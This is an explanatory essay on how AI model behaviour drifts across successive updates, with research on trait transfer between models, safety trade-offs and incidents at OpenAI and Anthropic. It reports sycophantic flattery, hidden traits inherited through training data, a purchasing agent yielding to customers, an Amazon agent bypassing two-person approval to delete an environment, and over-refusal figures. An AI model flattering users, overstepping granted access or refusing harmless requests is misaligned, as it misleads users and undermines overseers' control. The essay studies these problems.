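Models now help train other models at several stages, which Feng and colleagues list as writing training data, filtering it, labelling which answers are better and judging a model's output. A trait could pass from one generation of models to the next at each of these stages.

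Suppose a company's model has become slightly too willing to act without asking. The company has it write 50,000 conversations to train its successor, which starts from the same original model. Reviewers read a sample, find nothing wrong and approve it. The successor could still pick up the trait from the conversations, even though it was not built from the old model's weights. If so, going back to the original weights would not help if the company then trained them on the same conversations.

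The old model can pass on traits without writing the data. In a method called on-policy distillation, the student writes text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues found that preferences also pass this way, with fewer training steps. A few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that traits can also pass through the scores that a judge model gives a student's answers. Transfer was weaker when the judge came from a different model family.

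Whether drift grows over many generations depends on how much of it each generation inherits. Suppose every generation starts from the same original weights, inherits a fraction *f* of its predecessor's drift and adds one point. The total then levels off, as in the earlier model with a correcting force. It reaches 2 points if each generation inherits half, and 10 if each inherits nine-tenths. If the successor instead starts from its predecessor's weights, it keeps any drift that its own training does not remove, so *f* may be close to 1. The experiments on subliminal learning involve one teacher and one student, so they do not directly measure how *f* behaves over a longer chain. The value of *f* will matter more if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

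### What reduces the drift, and what it costs

One remedy for forgetting is to keep training the model on the old behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to every 5,000 task examples and used them in two ways. In the first, they trained the model to give the supplied answers, which were refusals for harmful requests and compliant responses for harmless ones. In the second, they trained it to match the original model's probabilities on the same examples. The table gives averages over three training orders. "Harmful" is the attack success rate, and "over-refusal" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

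| Training | Mistral: harmful | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Learn the supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Match the original model | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on the supplied answers made both models much safer than the originals, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Training to match the original model had a smaller downside and prevented drift in the strict sense better, since both measures stayed close to the baseline. This is useful only if the baseline was acceptable. Mistral complied with about half of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, and matching the original model largely preserved that fault.

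Neither method noticeably reduced task performance. Mistral's average code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 whichever method the researchers used. A company that tracked only task scores would therefore miss both the increase in refused requests and the original loss of safety.

Another approach limits how the weights can move. Guo and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-2-7B after three fine-tunings.

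| Method | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| No countermeasure | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Penalty for changing weights that earlier tasks relied on | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor, their own method, estimates which directions of change in the weights affect safety most and removes most of each update's movement in those directions. In the formula above, this brings ∇S · ∇L closer to zero. After each fine-tuning, it compares the model's refusal rate with the original and adds safety training if the rate has dropped by more than 5%. This makes each training step about 18% slower. SafeAnchor slowed the drift but did not stop it, and after five fine-tunings the safety score was 81.6.

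Intervening only when necessary may reduce this drawback. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel (2026) estimates the safety risk continuously during training and uses the estimate to restrict updates. Goel reports that models with 3 to 8 billion weights stayed safe and remained competitive on their tasks.

Repairing a model afterwards seems harder. After one of the Absolute-Zero models had trained itself, Shao and colleagues gave it a short round of safety training. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

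Limiting how far the weights move can also backfire when the training data come from another model. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a student whose weights could all change named the teacher's favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student trained with the most restrictive form of LoRA named it 87% of the time. Penalising large changes to the weights strengthened transfer too. The researchers suggest that restrictions favour simple solutions, and that acquiring the teacher's preference may be a simpler way to reproduce the teacher's lists of numbers than learning many small details about numbers. A company that restricts training to protect refusals could therefore make its model more likely to inherit a hidden trait.

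Using a teacher or judge from a different model family should reduce that risk, since transfer between families is usually weaker. Some risk remains, especially when the data are ordinary text instead of numbers. Feng and colleagues describe earlier work in which preferences passed between different models through filtered answers to everyday questions. People and AI judges who read those answers could often find faint traces of the preference.

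## Has it happened in deployed products?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also published accounts of three faults in deployed products. The accounts are detailed enough to check each fault against the definition of compositional drift: every update was acceptable when made, the behaviour depended on more than one of them, and no one authorised it. The case that fits best, a growing tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins, did almost no harm. The most serious case, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, fits only if OpenAI's early explanation is right. The third, a decline in Anthropic's coding agent, was mostly separate faults that occurred close together.

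### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), describes how ChatGPT told a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea that it "has potential".

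OpenAI builds such updates from many small changes. Its staff test the changes separately, combine them in one model, and test that model before release. The candidate changes in April included some to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI says each had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

During training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

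An invented example shows how harmless changes could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest response one point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering response two points higher. Training favours the response with the higher weighted total.

| Version | Weight of primary signal | Weight of user feedback | Advantage of the honest response |
|---|---|---|---|
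| Before the update | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| After one change | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| After two changes | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

After one change, training still favours honesty. After the second, it favours flattery, and every further training step pushes the model the same way.

The combined model passed most of OpenAI's checks. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing four employees, that these users were also more likely to come back every day. But this test measured approval and use, and the new reward signal had trained the model to win approval. A flattering model would be expected to do well on both measures. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release tracked sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed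 an evaluation for it in 2022.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because test users had liked it. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

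Users complained as soon as the update was out. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, three days after completing the release, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The first condition is probably met, since OpenAI had tested the changes separately and found them useful. The second is less certain. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment", and its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed only an excessive focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. If the feedback signal alone would have made the model sycophantic, this was an ordinary bad update. OpenAI could test this by retraining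 the model with one change left out at a time, but neither of its statements reports such a comparison.

The third condition is also open to dispute. OpenAI approved the complete model, but the tests behind that approval did not measure flattery, which the company's published guidelines for its models discourage. If the employees' account is accurate, OpenAI overruled a specific warning, and the launch looks more like a poor decision than a series of changes whose combined effect nobody could see.

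The months before the April update may fit the definition better. After users complained about that update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that the rollback restored. The company kept that version to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. In March, Altman had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Flattery therefore seems to have grown over at least two releases, with the second increase large enough to be widely noticed. The rollback removed only that second increase. A rollback that treats the previous version as the baseline has the same weakness as step review.

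It is hard to say how much harm the April version did. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but they had the new version for only a few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Those cases concern ChatGPT in general, and no one has shown how many involved this update.

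Sycophancy also continued after GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit, found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the ChatGPT interface but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The audit also compared its results from early October 2025 with an earlier benchmark's results from mid-August. Both used the same 14 prompts and tested the models through the developer API. GPT-4o behaved about the same in both, while GPT-5's pattern of good and bad behaviour reversed completely. Because GPT-4o's results were stable, a difference in test methods is a less likely explanation for the reversal, but it is still possible. An outsider also cannot tell from this comparison what OpenAI changed, or whether it changed anything.

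### Claude Code's three changes

In early March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Date | Change | Reason | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen | 7 April |
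| 26 March | Older reasoning deleted from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Resuming a session would be faster and cheaper | 10 April |
| 16 April | Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and 100 in final responses unless the task needed more | The new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordy | 20 April |

The second change contained a bug. Anthropic meant the software to delete the agent's old reasoning once, when the user returned, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working but increasingly lost track of the reasons for its actions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also drained customers' usage allowances faster, because the agent could no longer reuse stored text.

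Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Each change affected a different set of users on a different schedule, so the overall effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The lower default and the bug were both active between 26 March and 7 April, so a user who complained then might have been affected by either, both or neither. An engineer who found one cause could not assume that it explained all the reports.

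Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One, run only inside Anthropic, concerned how the software queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. So updates can interact to hide a fault as well as to cause one. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

All three problems were in the software around the models, not in the models' weights, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post that takes its title from Anthropic's. A reviewer who tested the same models through Anthropic's API would not have found these problems, because the changes did not affect the API.

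Despite the overlap, the case as a whole does not fit the definition well, because Anthropic authorised the lower reasoning default as a trade-off. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. The company explained the change to users inside the product, though many disliked the result.

The bug fits the pattern of compositional drift least well. Although it was hard to find, it lay in a single update and made the agent forgetful on its own, so nothing accumulated. The reviewers had also approved something different from what the software did. They were not obviously careless, since the bug got past several human and automated code reviews, as well as tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the other code it depended on, the model found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

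The length instruction is a better candidate. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time to see what each did. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", which would be an interaction effect.

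But the published result does not establish this. Removing a line from the full prompt shows its effect when the other lines are present. Anthropic would also have to test the line with the other recent changes removed. If it still caused a 3% drop, the instruction was bad on its own. The company had fixed the first two problems by 16 April, so the instruction cannot have combined with either of them.

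### Why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins

The third case began with a harmless habit. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff looked for verbal tics in its responses. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the search. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time.

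The habit grew with later models. After the release of GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response with this personality as without it.

The Nerdy personality had its own system prompt, which called for playful language, and its own reward in training. OpenAI's staff compared responses to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to responses with those words. Nobody had intended this. The reward's designers wanted a playful style, and mentioning creatures was one way to be playful.

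The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI tracked the habit during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could then carry the habit further:

1. The reward favours playful responses, and some of these mention goblins.
2. The model mentions goblins more often in the responses it writes during training.
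3. OpenAI uses some of the model's responses as examples for fine-tuning.
4. The fine-tuned model mentions goblins more readily still.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The model also overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", although most of its uses of "frog" were relevant.

This case clearly meets the third condition, since nobody at OpenAI decided that its models should talk about goblins. It probably also meets the first, because a reviewer could reasonably approve a reward for playful language and would have no reason to reject a model over a single goblin in an answer. OpenAI measured the increase in goblin mentions after GPT-5.1 and let it pass, much as a reviewer might ignore a small loss of caution.

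The second condition is harder to judge, because one reward started the habit and had already spread it beyond the Nerdy personality. But that reward does not fully explain why GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. Fine-tuning on earlier models' responses would explain how the habit survived and grew. OpenAI reports no comparison of models trained with and without those responses, so it is unclear how much each step contributed. Even so, this is the clearest of the three cases in which a trait built up over several versions of a product.

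OpenAI removed the source of the habit too late to keep it out of GPT-5.5. In mid-March 2026, the company retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. When employees tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they immediately noticed the goblins, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and allowed such creatures only when "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction left the tendency in the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

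The case was unusually easy to investigate because the habit involved a word that anyone could count. If a reward had made the models slightly too confident, for example, no simple search of the fine-tuning data would have revealed the problem.

### What incident databases add

Three cases that companies chose to publish cannot show how common compositional drift is. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure between people and AI agents. One of these is "accumulated behavioral drift", in which repeated interaction moves an agent away from its intended role or from what its user currently wants. It includes 56 incidents, or about 8%, though an incident could belong to more than one category.

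They searched 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents for any that named one of 98 agent products, carried the databases' own "agentic" tag, or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each candidate against its news sources and excluded 255 in which the system was not an agent, no failure occurred, or the failure did not arise between the agent and people.

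In 43 of the 56 drift incidents, a person was involved in each contribution the agent made. In the other 13, the agent worked more independently. Wang and colleagues say drift in the first group most often came from adaptation, in which the system carried something over from earlier exchanges.

Their category overlaps only partly with compositional drift. One example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became racist and abusive within sixteen hours of its release in 2016 as it adapted to harmful messages. If users sent those messages to corrupt it, the case is closer to memory poisoning. In another, ChatGPT began to call users by first names that it had inferred from earlier conversations, even when they had switched off memory. A single faulty feature may have caused this.

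The closest example is a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and hand out goods. It eventually set prices to zero, bought a live fish and went broke. Small changes accumulated if each concession made the next one easier, but the agent may have given in to each customer independently, with only the losses adding up. Telling which happened would require the agent's records, which news reports seldom include.

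Some relevant incidents may also fall under other headings. Wang and colleagues put 44 incidents in a category for authority that extends beyond its original purpose, as happened with the approved vendor in the purchasing example. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned a bug to Kiro, the company's coding agent. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated a software environment, taking a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The engineer's access and the task may each have been reasonable on their own, so this looks like an interaction effect, although it arose within a single task and not through a series of lasting updates.

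The counts are a poor guide to how common these incidents are. The databases contain what journalists and others reported, so they may over-represent severe harm, consumer products and events covered in English. They rarely include failures that a company caught internally or that nobody noticed, and gradual drift is especially easy to miss. There is also no count of the agents in use, so nobody can turn the 56 incidents into a rate. For these reasons, Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about prevalence.

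The search also missed some reported incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records the search had not selected, and 23 qualified. If the rest qualify at the same rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of those that belonged in the collection. The two coders also agreed less on drift than on any other category, though their agreement was still fairly good at 0.74, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect.

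### The three product cases compared

User complaints helped expose all three problems after the products had passed their makers' tests. Some changes were easier to reverse than others, largely because of where they were made. Anthropic removed a line from a prompt within days, and OpenAI replaced a whole model in about 24 hours. The goblins were harder to remove because they had entered the data for the next model.

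| | GPT-4o | Claude Code | Goblins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Changes for user feedback, memory and fresher data, combined in one release | Lower reasoning default, faulty deletion of old reasoning, length instruction | Reward for one personality, followed by fine-tuning on models' own responses |
| Who approved them | OpenAI, despite some testers' doubts | Anthropic, after internal tests | OpenAI, unaware that the reward favoured creatures |
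| Time to detection | Two days after full release | Complaints soon after the first change; over a week to find the bug | First measured in November 2025; cause found about four months later |
| Harm | Validation of doubts, anger and impulsive plans; serious cases not counted | Poorer coding help and allowances that ran out faster | Odd wording |
| Did reversal work? | Partly; the restored version was also sycophantic | Yes; all three problems resolved by 20 April | Partly; mentions fell in GPT-5.4 but rose again in GPT-5.5 |
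| Fit with the definition | Plausible but unproven | Poor, except perhaps for the length instruction | Good, though one reward started it |

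## What does software engineering know about drift?

Ordinary software can also go wrong through a series of reasonable changes. Engineers began studying this in large programs in the 1970s, and later studied it in telephone networks and groups of servers. Some of their remedies suit AI agents well, but others depend on an engineer being able to read the part that changed or say exactly what it should do.

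### Lehman's laws

The computer scientist Meir Lehman studied how large programs change over the years. In *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, Lehman (1980) reports that maintenance already took about 70% of US spending on programs in 1977.

*On Understanding Laws, Evolution, and Conservation in the Large-Program Life Cycle* (Lehman, 1979) proposed five laws of program evolution, based on about eight programs. Under the law of continuing change, a program has to keep changing as the world around it changes, or it becomes less useful. Under the law of increasing complexity, these changes make the program's structure worse unless someone works to maintain it.

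Lehman's explanation is that managers choose goals with a visible benefit, such as a new function or an earlier delivery date. Keeping the code well organised only prevents later trouble, so it rarely becomes a goal. Suppose a payroll program needs to calculate tax on bonuses, and a programmer copies the existing tax calculation to save time. The new function works, but when the tax rate changes a year later, a colleague updates one copy and misses the other.

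Lehman also found that, in the three systems with suitable data, releases that grew the program by more than about twice the average tended to be late, over budget and full of faults. He argued that people have to understand each change in the context of all the others, so the effort grows at least with the square of the amount of change. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which combined several changes in one release, carried this kind of risk. Smaller releases are easier to understand, but they give reviewers more small steps to approve.

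Later evidence supports only some of the laws. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen tested an expanded list of eight on nine open-source programs, covering 705 releases and a combined 108 years of history. Only continuing change and continuing growth held for every program. An article in the technology magazine Bits&Chips reports a survey of hundreds of people that found no correlation between a system's age and its technical debt (the extra work that earlier design choices create), so decay doesn't seem inevitable. The law of increasing complexity allows for this by making an exception for programs that people maintain. That exception also makes the law hard to refute, because when a program stays in good order, one can always suppose that someone maintained it.

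### Architectural erosion and architectural drift

A program's architecture is its main parts, the connections between them and the rules they have to follow. Perry and Wolf (1992), in *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, distinguish two ways it can deteriorate. Architectural erosion comes from violating the architecture, which they compare to removing a load-bearing wall. Architectural drift comes from making changes without regard for the overall design, which gradually becomes unclear.

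Suppose a shop's software must send every payment through one module that checks spending limits. If a programmer lets the returns page pay customers directly, that is erosion. If five teams each build discounts differently but still send payments through the module, that is drift. They have broken no rule, but the code is now so confusing that a new programmer doesn't realise what the module is for and builds a payment route around it. Perry and Wolf expected drift to make systems hard to adapt more often than it caused disasters, but warned that it makes violations easier.

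Architectural drift is closer to compositional drift than architectural erosion is, because erosion involves violations of the design, and a reviewer who knew the design could catch a violation by looking at a single change. But architectural drift concerns a program's structure, and a badly structured program can still do what its users expect. The terms are also used more loosely now. *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021) applies "erosion" to any divergence between the intended architecture and the one programmers built.

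Van Gurp and Bosch, in *Design Erosion*, show how good decisions can lead to a poor design. They wrote a small simulator of a cash machine and revised it four times, mostly choosing the best design for each new set of requirements even when it took more work. The first version took typed commands. When they added windows and text boxes, they passed the text through a channel that imitated typing, which let them keep most of the old code. By the fifth version, this arrangement made little sense to anyone who didn't know its history. An agent's instruction can be similarly hard to understand when everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

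Van Gurp and Bosch conclude that erosion is inevitable with current methods. Their evidence is one small program they wrote themselves, which is weak support for such a broad claim. But it shows that a team can make sensible choices throughout and still end up with a design it would not choose from scratch.

### Servers that drift apart

*Phoenix Server*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, defines configuration drift as unrecorded ad hoc changes to a system's configuration. Suppose a company sets up three identical servers. An engineer raises a memory limit on one of them during a failure, and a colleague installs a newer software library on another. The third gets neither change. Six months later, the same update works on one server and crashes the other two. *Snowflakes as code* says such differences once made installing an application a laborious process of tweaking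 and fixing.

A record of changes needs to include their order, because order can affect the result. *Why Order Matters* (Traugott and Brown, 2002) describes earlier work on software packages for the Linux operating system, where installing the same packages in a different order could produce a different result, even when the packages listed no dependence on one another. This can happen if two packages contain different versions of the same file and the one installed later overwrites the other's version. Order can also matter in fine-tuning, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found when they trained models on the same tasks in different orders.

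Engineers can correct drift with a tool that repeatedly applies a central description of how each server should be configured. *Configuration Synchronization* explains that if someone changes a server by hand, the tool reverses the change the next time it runs. This process resembles the correcting force in the earlier model of accumulation and has the same limit, since it corrects only the settings in the description.

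A more thorough method is to rebuild the whole server from a known starting point. Traugott and Brown suggest asking how a company would replace its oldest and most complex machine if someone destroyed it. The machine has probably not drifted if software could repeat years of changes in the right order within an hour, leaving only users' data to restore from backup. *Immutable Server* recommends never modifying a running server. Instead, engineers change the server's description, build a new server from it and discard the old one.

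### Telephone services that conflict

Telephone companies ran into the problem of interacting updates when computers began to control their exchanges. They could then sell features such as call forwarding, which different developers usually added at different times. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature interaction*, give the example of a customer who has both call waiting, which signals a second call, and a feature that forwards calls when the line is busy. Each works alone, but when a second call arrives, only one of them can take effect.

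Other combinations defeat a safeguard. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes a case in which Carol blocks calls from Alice. Alice calls Bob, whose phone forwards the call to Carol and labels it as coming from Bob, so Carol's phone rings. The blocking feature checked the caller's number correctly, but the forwarding feature had changed it. The glove orders went wrong in a similar way, because the agent treated approval of a vendor as approval of a purchase.

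Zave stresses that some interactions are useful, and that the same interaction can be right or wrong depending on what people want. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, her calls should follow Bob to Carol's phone. If Bob is on holiday and Alice is borrowing his office, her calls should stop at his office phone. The settings are identical in both cases, so an engineer can't tell which result is correct without knowing why Alice and Bob chose them.

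Calder and colleagues consider manual inspection and simple testing impractical because there are so many possible combinations of features. Many researchers instead filter out combinations that are unlikely to cause trouble and examine the rest closely. Designers can also decide in advance which feature takes precedence. Zave describes a scheme in which each feature for handling a busy line has a priority, and only the active feature with the highest priority responds. Similarly, an operator could enforce an agent's spending limit in the payment software, so that the limit always overrides an instruction to prefer fast suppliers.

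### Changing anything changes everything

Machine learning makes it harder to predict how far a change will reach. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, summarised the problem as "changing anything changes everything". Training sets a model's weights together, so a change to one input can alter how the model uses all the others. The principle also applies to training settings and the choice of data.

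Suppose a model estimates how urgent a customer's message is from two signals, the wording of the message (*w*) and the customer's history of complaints (*h*). Each signal equals the true urgency plus independent random noise. If the urgency and both kinds of noise have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the best estimate is

(*w* + *h*) / 3

An engineer then improves the wording signal, cutting the variance of its noise to a quarter. After retraining, the best estimate is

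(4*w* + *h*) / 6

The weight on the complaint history has halved, from 1/3 to 1/6, although nobody changed that signal. For a customer who writes politely (*w* = 0) but has a long history of complaints (*h* = 3), urgency drops from 1 to 0.5. The model's average squared error also halves, so a test of overall accuracy would show only an improvement.

This weakens modular testing, in which engineers check one part of a system against an agreed description of what it should do. The new wording signal would pass such a test because it is more accurate, but the test would miss its side effect, which appears in how the model treats another signal. Sculley and colleagues similarly warn that when a system combines several models, improving one can make the whole system worse if that model's remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others.

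Many changes have effects too small to matter, but engineers often can't tell in advance which behaviour they can safely leave untested.

### How well do the remedies work?

Version control keeps every saved version of a file and records who changed it and when. This lets developers undo mistakes, as Anthropic did when it removed the length instruction from Claude Code's prompt, but it doesn't show which changes were mistakes. Regression tests help find them by checking after each change that the system still does what it did before. Traugott and Brown point out that a test can validate a change only under the conditions it covers. OpenAI's checks missed GPT-4o's flattery for this reason.

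An unrecorded change cannot survive on a server that engineers replace from a complete description, which is a strong argument for rebuilding. The evidence that rebuilding saves money is weaker. Traugott and Brown use the example of a company with 300 machines to calculate that most organisations would recover the cost in less than eight months. They say the result agrees with their experience, but one of them helped to create a tool for this method. Thoughtworks' *Moving to phoenix server pattern introduction* describes how one of the consultancy's teams adopted regular rebuilding after several months of work. This shows that the method is practical, but not how many failures it prevents.

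Restructuring can give a program a fresh start, but it can take years of work. Van Gurp and Bosch describe how Netscape released its web browser's code to the public, and developers decided after six months that it was beyond repair and started again from scratch. More than two years later they were still working on the new browser, and had already replaced one of its new components. Axis, a Swedish maker of network devices, spent two years on a new architecture, used it successfully for a few years and then began to replace that too.

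Calder and colleagues found too little published evidence to draw strong conclusions about whether software engineering techniques work for feature interaction. Few of the studies they reviewed had tested their methods at industrial scale.

### How far does the analogy hold?

The comparison with ordinary software works best for an agent's system prompt, tool permissions and settings. These are text, so an operator can compare two versions and restore either.

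Rebuilding from a declared specification transfers well to these parts. The clinics in the purchasing example could keep one file that lists the agent's model version, prompt, tools and permissions, and replace the running agent from it every week. An employee's unrecorded edit would then last a week at most. But rebuilding would also reproduce any changes that the company had approved and recorded, such as the preference for fast suppliers. For those, the clinics could rebuild the January agent and compare it with the current one.

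Memory is an awkward exception. Traugott and Brown leave users' data out of the description and restore it from backup, which makes sense when the data don't affect how the server is set up. But an agent's memory supplies instructions as well as data, so restoring it after a rebuild can bring the drift back.

The analogy also weakens when nobody can fully specify good behaviour. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a blog post about Lehman's paper of the same name, explains his distinction between programs that have a complete specification and programs that become part of a human activity. A program that sorts names alphabetically belongs to the first group, and a programmer can prove it correct. People have to judge programs in the second group by their results, which may change the activity the programs serve. Much ordinary business software belongs to the second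 group too, but agents handle more open-ended requests, so a larger share of their behaviour has no agreed right answer to test against.

Varying outputs are a more distinctive problem. An ordinary regression test usually gives the same result each time, but an agent may handle a request well once and badly the next time. If it makes a certain mistake in 2% of runs, a tester needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Requiring every test to pass also rejects good versions. An agent that passes each of 200 independent tests 99.5% of the time will pass all of them in only 37% of attempts. Engineers who see a failure may therefore assume it was bad luck and run the tests again.

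Model weights are even harder to track. A company can store and restore them exactly, but comparing two versions shows only which numbers changed, not what the change does. Training also involves random choices, so a second run may produce a different model, and the company has to keep the weights themselves as well as the data and settings that produced them.

In modular software, a programmer who changes a payroll program's tax calculation can often show that the code for printing addresses never uses it, and can then skip the address tests. A model's weights have no comparable boundary between skills, so engineers who train a model to write better code also have to test whether it still refuses harmful requests.

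## What do accidents, policies and institutions teach?

A series of steps that each seemed reasonable can also leave an organisation in a state nobody chose. Accident researchers and political scientists have studied this for decades. Their work helps explain what keeps pushing the steps in one direction, which the history of software mostly leaves unexplained.

### How work moves towards the edge of safety

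On 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) traces the accident back to decisions made in separate departments. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. Managers had moved it to Zeebrugge, where the crew needed a different docking procedure, and had put the crew under time pressure. The people making these decisions were each trying to keep costs down, and none of them could see how their decisions fitted together.

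Rasmussen models a way of working as a point in a space with three edges. Beyond the first, the company goes out of business; beyond the second, the work is more than people will put up with; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Between the edges, people can choose how to do their jobs, and they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Managers demand efficiency to keep the company in business, and workers look for easier methods to keep their workload bearable. Both pressures push the work towards the edge where it becomes unsafe.

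Both pressures appear in the purchasing example. The operations team wanted faster deliveries, and the manager was tired of confirming orders for printer paper. Neither wanted the agent to spend more freely, but both changes had that effect.

In the earlier model of accumulation, the two pressures are the push and the small variations are the noise. Rasmussen adds an edge that a system may be unable to come back from. If the edge is 15 points from the baseline, the score has about a 12% chance of crossing it at some point over 100 updates with no push. With a push of 0.2 per update, the chance is about 77%. A system that crosses the edge and comes back may look fine at the next review even if an accident has already happened.

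Hazardous plants usually have several safeguards, so breaking one often has no visible effect. How close one person's actions come to causing an accident then depends on which safeguards other people have weakened. For example, when the clinics cut the purchasing agent's explanations, the reviewer thought the change was harmless because they assumed the agent still asked before ordering. Rasmussen concludes that when pressure to save money dominates, layered defences are likely to decay over time.

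Rasmussen is sceptical of two common remedies. When engineers widen the safety margin, people tend to adapt and use up the extra room, and he cites radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. Safety campaigns counter the pressure from cost and workload only while they last. With the numbers above, even a campaign that exactly cancelled that pressure would leave the 12% chance of crossing the edge, because the random changes would still add up. A correction that removed a tenth of the displacement before each update would make crossing almost impossible. Rasmussen prefers to make the edge visible to the people working near it and let them practise dealing with it.

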